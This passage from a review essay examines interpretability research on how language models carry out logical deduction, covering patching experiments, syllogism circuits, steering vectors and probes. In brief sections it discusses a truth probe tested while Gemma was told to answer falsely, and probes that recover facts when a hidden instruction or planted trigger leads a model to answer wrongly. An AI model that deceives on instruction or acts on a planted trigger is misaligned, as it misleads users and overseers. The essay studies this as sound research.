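| None | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| All four groups | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| All except the rule-locating heads | −0.97 | −1.02 |
| All except the heads that carry the result | −0.40 | −0.99 |
| All except the fact heads | 0.17 | −0.25 |
| All except the final heads | −1.11 | −0.89 |

The four groups together restore nearly the whole lead. Without the fact heads, the other three groups still raise Gemma's score from −1 to 0.17, which is 58% of the way to a normal run. This doesn't fit Hong and colleagues' description of the effect as almost trivial when they leave out any one group.

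The sufficiency result is also limited, because it shows that the 13 heads are enough to make the answer follow the question, but not that they are enough to solve the problem. The two prompts are identical up to the letter in the question, and these models process text from left to right, so all states for the rules and facts are the same in both runs. Holding heads fixed doesn't change those states, so the test leaves intact whatever the model works out about the rules and facts before the question. The feed-forward components also run freely throughout. Hong and colleagues accept a limit of this kind, since they define their circuit as the parts that are sensitive to the question.

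### A truth value, a location or a route?

Changing the question from M to S changes the answer from K to R, but K and R are both true. A network that found the right rule and copied a letter from it could respond the same way. The swap identifies a path from the question to the answer but doesn't show whether that path carries a truth value.

In a second experiment, the researchers swapped the positions of the two rules, which leaves the correct answer unchanged, and copied only the rules' keys from the swapped prompt. A head searching for M then finds M's key at the other rule's position and copies the wrong rule's values. In both Gemma 2 9B and Mistral, the keys whose replacement most harmed the model's answers belonged mainly to the rule-locating heads. This is good evidence that these heads look up a rule by its conclusion. It is still uncertain whether they retrieve the rule's content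 or only a pointer to its place in the text.

The experiment that comes closest to testing a truth value changes the prompt so that K is false and L is true, which means the proof should begin with L. In Mistral, copying the keys of the facts for one small group of heads produced about 34% of the full change in the answer, and no other keys had nearly as large an effect. Copying the query of one of the final heads produced about 28%. These heads evidently respond to which fact is true, but they may be responding to the word "true" next to a letter, because the prompt states these truth values outright. The model has to derive the value of M, which is true both before and after the change.

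Gemma 2 27B has additional heads that attend to the words "and" and "or". If K is true and L is false, a proof for "K or L" cites K, while a proof for "K and L" cites L, because L makes the conclusion false. Copying the outputs of two heads in layer 23 from a prompt with one operator to a prompt with the other strongly affected the answer. However, the two prompts differed only in the operator, so the result would have been the same whether the copied outputs carried the operator or the answer.

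A different source could distinguish them. Suppose the source has "K and L implies M" with K false and L true, so its proof begins with K. Copying only the operator into the original problem should change the answer from K to L, while copying the answer should leave it at K. The minimum standard set out earlier requires this kind of pair for a claim of use. The analysis of the 27B model was also less thorough than that of the smaller ones because computing power was limited.

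A network trained on a logic task can use a different mechanism from a pretrained one, so it is an unreliable guide to how the pretrained one works. Hong and colleagues trained a three-layer transformer from scratch on the same kind of problem, and it reached 100% accuracy. For questions about the simpler rule, a linear probe could already read the answer at the question's position after the second layer. In the large pretrained models, most of the relevant processing began only at that position, in clearly separate groups of heads.

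### Syllogisms and repeated words

In *Reasoning Circuits in Language Models*, Kim, Valentino and Freitas (2024) looked for a mechanism in GPT-2 Medium, which has 345 million parameters and no instruction training. The model has to complete "All X are Y. All Y are Z. Therefore, all X are", and it succeeds if it gives Z a higher probability than Y.

They changed the second Y to an unused letter, which breaks the link between the premises and makes Y the better completion. Copying states from the intact run showed which heads brought back the preference for Z. From this and a second experiment, which replaced all the terms, they reconstructed four stages:

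1. Some heads match "X are" in the conclusion to "X are" in the first premise, and raise the score of Y, the word that followed it there.
2. Other heads detect that Y has occurred twice.
3. One head in layer 11 lowers the score of Y.
4. Later heads copy Z to the last position.

To test necessity, the researchers replaced the outputs of these heads with their averages, and performance fell. To test sufficiency, they replaced the outputs of all the other heads instead. Performance recovered completely on syllogisms with letters, and recovered well on those with real words and true premises. With false premises, such as "All people are blond", these heads were still necessary but no longer sufficient.

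Another swap, replacing the first term, X, suggests why. X shouldn't affect the preference for Z over Y, and replacing it made no difference on average when the terms were letters. When they were words, it lowered Z's lead by an average of 0.66, though the effect varied a lot between examples (standard deviation 1.27). Kim and colleagues conclude that heads carrying knowledge about the world interfere with the circuit.

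This circuit uses the variable "Y has already occurred twice", which is a fact about the text. GPT-2 similarly avoids the repeated name in the sentences about Mary and John. Avoiding the repeated term gives the right answer in a valid syllogism of this form. It would give the wrong one for "All X are Y. All Z are Y. Therefore, all X are", where Y also occurs twice but nothing about Z follows. The generalisation tests covered only valid forms, so they don't show whether the circuit responds to validity or to repetition.

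Kim and colleagues tested the circuit on 15 valid forms. It was necessary and sufficient for all four forms on which GPT-2 scored at least 60%, where guessing would give 50%. The model's errors also fit the copying account. In eight of the 15 forms, a premise links the conclusion's first term to the middle term, as "all X are Y" does, so the model has a wrong word to copy. GPT-2's average accuracy was 29% on these eight and 53% on the other seven. The forms also differ in other respects, such as negation, so this is only a rough check.

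Pythia 410M, Pythia 1B and Llama 3.2 1B showed similar patterns. In Qwen 2.5, the suppression happened at the last position instead. A GPT-2 Medium fine-tuned on argumentative texts had almost the same activation patterns as the original, which suggests that the mechanism came from pretraining.

### Valid or merely plausible?

Larger models also let beliefs interfere with logic. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested ten instruction-trained models from the Qwen and Gemma families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The models had to judge whether syllogisms were valid, regardless of whether the conclusion was true in the real world. These are the accuracies of Qwen 2.5 32B when it answered immediately:

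| Syllogism | Plausible conclusion | Implausible conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | 100.0% | 60.9% |
| Invalid | 67.5% | 98.0% |

Plausibility raised accuracy by 39.1 points when the argument was valid and lowered it by 30.5 points when it was invalid. The content effect is the average of the two, 34.8 points. It fell to 9.6 points when the model wrote out its reasoning first.

The proposed variables are validity and plausibility. For each layer, the researchers took the average state before the model answered "valid" and subtracted the average state before it answered "invalid". They computed a plausibility vector in the same way from a separate task, in which the model judged single statements true or false. They then steered the model by adding or subtracting each vector to oppose its original answer. In late layers, each vector flipped nearly all answers in its own task. Each vector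 also flipped many answers in the other task.

This shows that the two judgements share a direction that later layers respond to. The cosine similarity between the vectors was 0.48 to 0.64 in the two main models. Validity had similarities between −0.17 and 0.13 with two control concepts (whether content is harmless and which of two words is more general), so a direction common to all two-way choices can't explain the overlap.

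But the result doesn't show that the model uses validity as a step in its reasoning. The researchers took states from the position just before the answer and sorted them by the model's own answers. In a late layer, the difference between states sorted this way has to include the answer, so adding that difference should flip the answer however the model reached it. Testing whether validity is an intermediate variable would require a task in which later layers still have to combine it with something else, such as an instruction to reverse the labels.

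Across 57 combinations of model and prompt, those with more similar vectors tended to have larger content effects. But when models wrote out their reasoning, the content effect shrank without a significant change in the similarity. Bertolazzi and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't explain this.

They also reduced the bias by adding the difference between the average states in the two tasks. In Qwen 2.5 32B, the content effect fell from 34.8 to 7.2 points, but accuracy rose only from 81.6% to 82.2%. The model made about as many mistakes as before, but they depended less on plausibility.

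### Steering towards the right answer

Valentino, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, built their vector differently, by averaging the states that led to correct judgements of validity and subtracting the average of those that led to wrong ones. Adding this vector generally made the models more accurate on invalid arguments, and subtracting it made them more accurate on valid ones. This suggests that adding it mostly pushed the models towards answering "invalid", whereas adding a vector that represented good reasoning should help with all syllogisms.

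A fixed push can still help a model that leans too far the other way. Llama 3.2 1B, for example, improved from 58.2% to 73.6%. For Llama 3.2 3B, no fixed push gave a better balance of accuracy and bias, so the researchers made the sign of the push depend on the input. They compared each state with stored states from labelled examples, used a vote over the labels of the nearest ones to predict whether the argument was valid, and pushed the answer accordingly. This raised accuracy from 77.8% to 92.6%.

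The nearest-neighbour vote is a probe, and the push inserts its prediction into the model. The gain is therefore good evidence that Llama's states contain more information about validity than its answers reflect, but not that the model uses this information. On Qwen 2.5 3B, the same method left accuracy unchanged at 85.3%.

All eight models were instruction-tuned. Valentino and colleagues also applied the fixed vectors to ProntoQA, a set of deduction problems with several premises. Accuracy rose from 49.6% to 53.6% in Llama 3.2 1B and from 53.6% to 56.4% in Qwen 2.5 7B, but fell from 62.2% to 52.2% in Gemma 2 9B. A vector that encoded validity in general should have transferred more consistently.

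### Patterns that survive a change of words

A variable that isn't tied to particular words would be a better candidate for abstract reasoning. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, used patterns such as ABBA, which both "cat dog dog cat" and "oil pig pig oil" follow. They trained probes to identify the pattern in sequences from one vocabulary, then tested them on sequences from a second vocabulary that shared no words with the first, so a probe that had memorised words would fail.

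The probes took as input what each layer added to the running vector. Accuracy was highest in the middle layers, where the identity of the visible word was harder to recover. Probes can therefore decode the pattern in these layers, in a form that carries over to new words.

Zhang and colleagues scored attention heads by how the sizes of their outputs varied together during reasoning. The score is meant to separate heads that combine information from heads that preserve it. In Qwen3 8B Base, which had only pretraining, the combining heads were concentrated in the middle layers. To test the heads' causal role, they removed heads from the instruction-trained Gemma 3 12B. Accuracy on reasoning tasks fell most when they removed combining heads, less when they removed random heads, and least when they removed preserving heads.

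These results show that the middle layers matter, but not that the damage comes from disrupting the patterns. The score doesn't refer to any pattern, and removing a head disturbs everything it carries. Swapping patterns between sequences could test the link. If the model uses the patterns, then replacing the one in a sequence about cats and dogs with one from a sequence about oil and pigs should make the model continue with cats and dogs in the new order.

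### A truth probe and an instruction to lie

Truth values have the same problem as validity, since a direction that separates true statements from false ones may only make the model more likely to output the word "True". *Decodability is Not Causality* examines a truth probe in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. When prompts told the model to answer factual questions wrongly, the probe still separated true statements from false ones at layer 20, with an AUROC of 0.98.

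The study splits the states into 16,384 features with a sparse autoencoder and ranks the features in two ways. One ranking measures how closely a feature's direction matches the probe's, and the other how sensitive the model's answer is to the feature. The top features in the two rankings overlap by only about 12%. The next step is to subtract selected features from the state and count how many answers flip between "True" and "False":

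| Features removed | Main test | Average of five samples | Held-out statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| High in both rankings | 13% to 27% | 10.5% | 12.2% |
| High only in the probe's ranking | 6% | 5.9% | 8.5% |
| Random | 1% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

The model still answered with one of the two words every time, so the deletions didn't simply break it. Removing 54 shared features gave the 27% figure, while removing 16 gave 13%. The gap between the first two rows is much smaller on held-out statements, which weren't used to choose the features. Removing the probe's whole direction flipped about 18% of answers, so the direction matters, but its weights alone are a poor guide to which features within it matter.

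The direction of the flips is further evidence of what these features encode. An instruction to lie reverses the correct response, as "not" does in the negation task. A model that follows the instruction answers "False" to a statement it represents as true, so removing the evidence that the statement is true should push the answer towards "True".

The opposite happened. Out of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only four changed the other way. The model had originally answered "True" 710 times, which explains part of the imbalance, but 12% of the "True" answers changed, compared with 4% of the "False" answers. This result is more consistent with features that favour the answer "True" than with features that hold a truth value for later layers to reverse.

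Gemma also often failed to follow the instruction to lie, giving the factually correct answer 40% of the time. This makes the setting a weak test of whether the model combines truth with an instruction. A stronger test would swap the truth value between statements under both honest and deceptive instructions, using a model that reliably follows both.

### Who has which property?

To reason from facts, a model has to track which property belongs to whom. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024) studied this in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, using Tülu 2 13B, an instruction-trained version of Llama 2. From a text about a judge called Anna and a chef called Paul, their probes recover propositions such as "Anna works as a judge". They identify the names and jobs with simple probes, then use a small set of directions, which they call the binding subspace,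 to determine which name goes with which job.

When the researchers swapped the two people's components in this subspace, the model tended to swap the jobs in its answers. The intervention leaves the names and jobs themselves in place, so the effect is good evidence that the model uses these directions to link names to jobs.

The probes also recovered the correct propositions when a hidden instruction, a planted trigger or gender bias led the model to answer wrongly, but this finding comes from decoding alone. Logical reasoning requires linking names to properties, but these swaps don't test whether the model infers one proposition from another.

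### Reasoning in written steps

When a model writes out its reasoning, the text can store intermediate results that the model would otherwise keep in its internal states. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) studied this kind of reasoning in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Phi-4 and two Qwen3 models, all trained further after pretraining. The prompts demonstrated a fixed format in which every step gives the facts proved so far, one or more facts selected from them, a rule and the new fact.

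The models were least confident at three points in a step: choosing a fact, deciding whether to add another, and choosing the rule. The researchers built pairs of prompts that require different choices at one of these points. For example, they replaced the fact written in a step with another proven fact that triggers a different rule. In another pair, they moved the content of the right rule to a different rule number.

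They then copied the outputs of attention heads from the original run into the altered one and measured how much this restored the original choice's lead over the alternative. They also copied outputs from the altered run into the original.

For each decision, copying the outputs of about 3% of the heads from the original run into the altered one, at the position just before the choice, restored most of the original behaviour. Copying them the other way largely removed it. The heads that read the facts and rules from the prompt were in earlier layers, and their effects were more spread out. Heads sensitive to the order in which the demonstrations explored the problem had weaker and less consistent effects.

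Removing the decision-related heads also sharply lowered accuracy on ProntoQA and on ProofWriter, another set of deduction problems, while removing equally many random heads had little effect. Without the decision-related heads, the models could still write steps in the right format, so the drop in accuracy wasn't just a failure to follow the template. Performance on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell less, by an amount that varied between models. The heads therefore matter especially for deduction but also contribute to other tasks.

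As with the operator heads in Gemma, these heads might carry the chosen word itself. They act at the position that predicts that word, so copying the choice would also restore the original behaviour. To distinguish copying the fact from copying the choice, suppose the original step uses fact A, which triggers rule 4, and fact K would trigger rule 2. In the source, the rules are numbered differently, so K triggers rule 4. Copying only fact K into the original step should change the choice to rule 2, while copying the choice would leave it at rule 4.

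The patching experiments also gave the models a correct chain of reasoning up to the decision, so the results show how the models continue from correct steps but not how they make mistakes on their own. This matters because Qwen3 8B got only about 65% of inference steps right, and Llama about 50%.

### How far the evidence reaches

The strongest models of late 2026 prove hard theorems, so they can clearly reach logically correct conclusions. A new proof can't come from a table of stored answers. The experiments here give only indirect evidence about how such models reach their conclusions, because they cover models with at most 32 billion parameters, mostly on problems that take one or a few steps.

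Models might produce long proofs by applying the same kinds of parts many times. The route-finding heads in Gemma and Mistral would be useful in any argument that cites earlier lines, and writing out a proof reduces how much a model has to work out between one word and the next. But stronger models may also encode variables that smaller ones lack, as the operator heads in Gemma 2 27B suggest. Hong and colleagues found no heads with a similar role in the 9B version, although they tested it only on problems with "or".

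Testing this directly requires access to the weights, which many developers of leading models keep private. If a system lets users edit its written reasoning, researchers without the weights could change "n is even" to "n is odd" in the middle of a proof and see whether the later steps change as the logic requires. If the model kept treating n as even, that would suggest the written line had little effect on the later steps. If the later steps changed correctly, we would know that they depend on the line, but not which internal variable carries its content. To find that variable, researchers with the weights would have to swap internal states between proofs, using pairs in which the premise and the next line predict different results.
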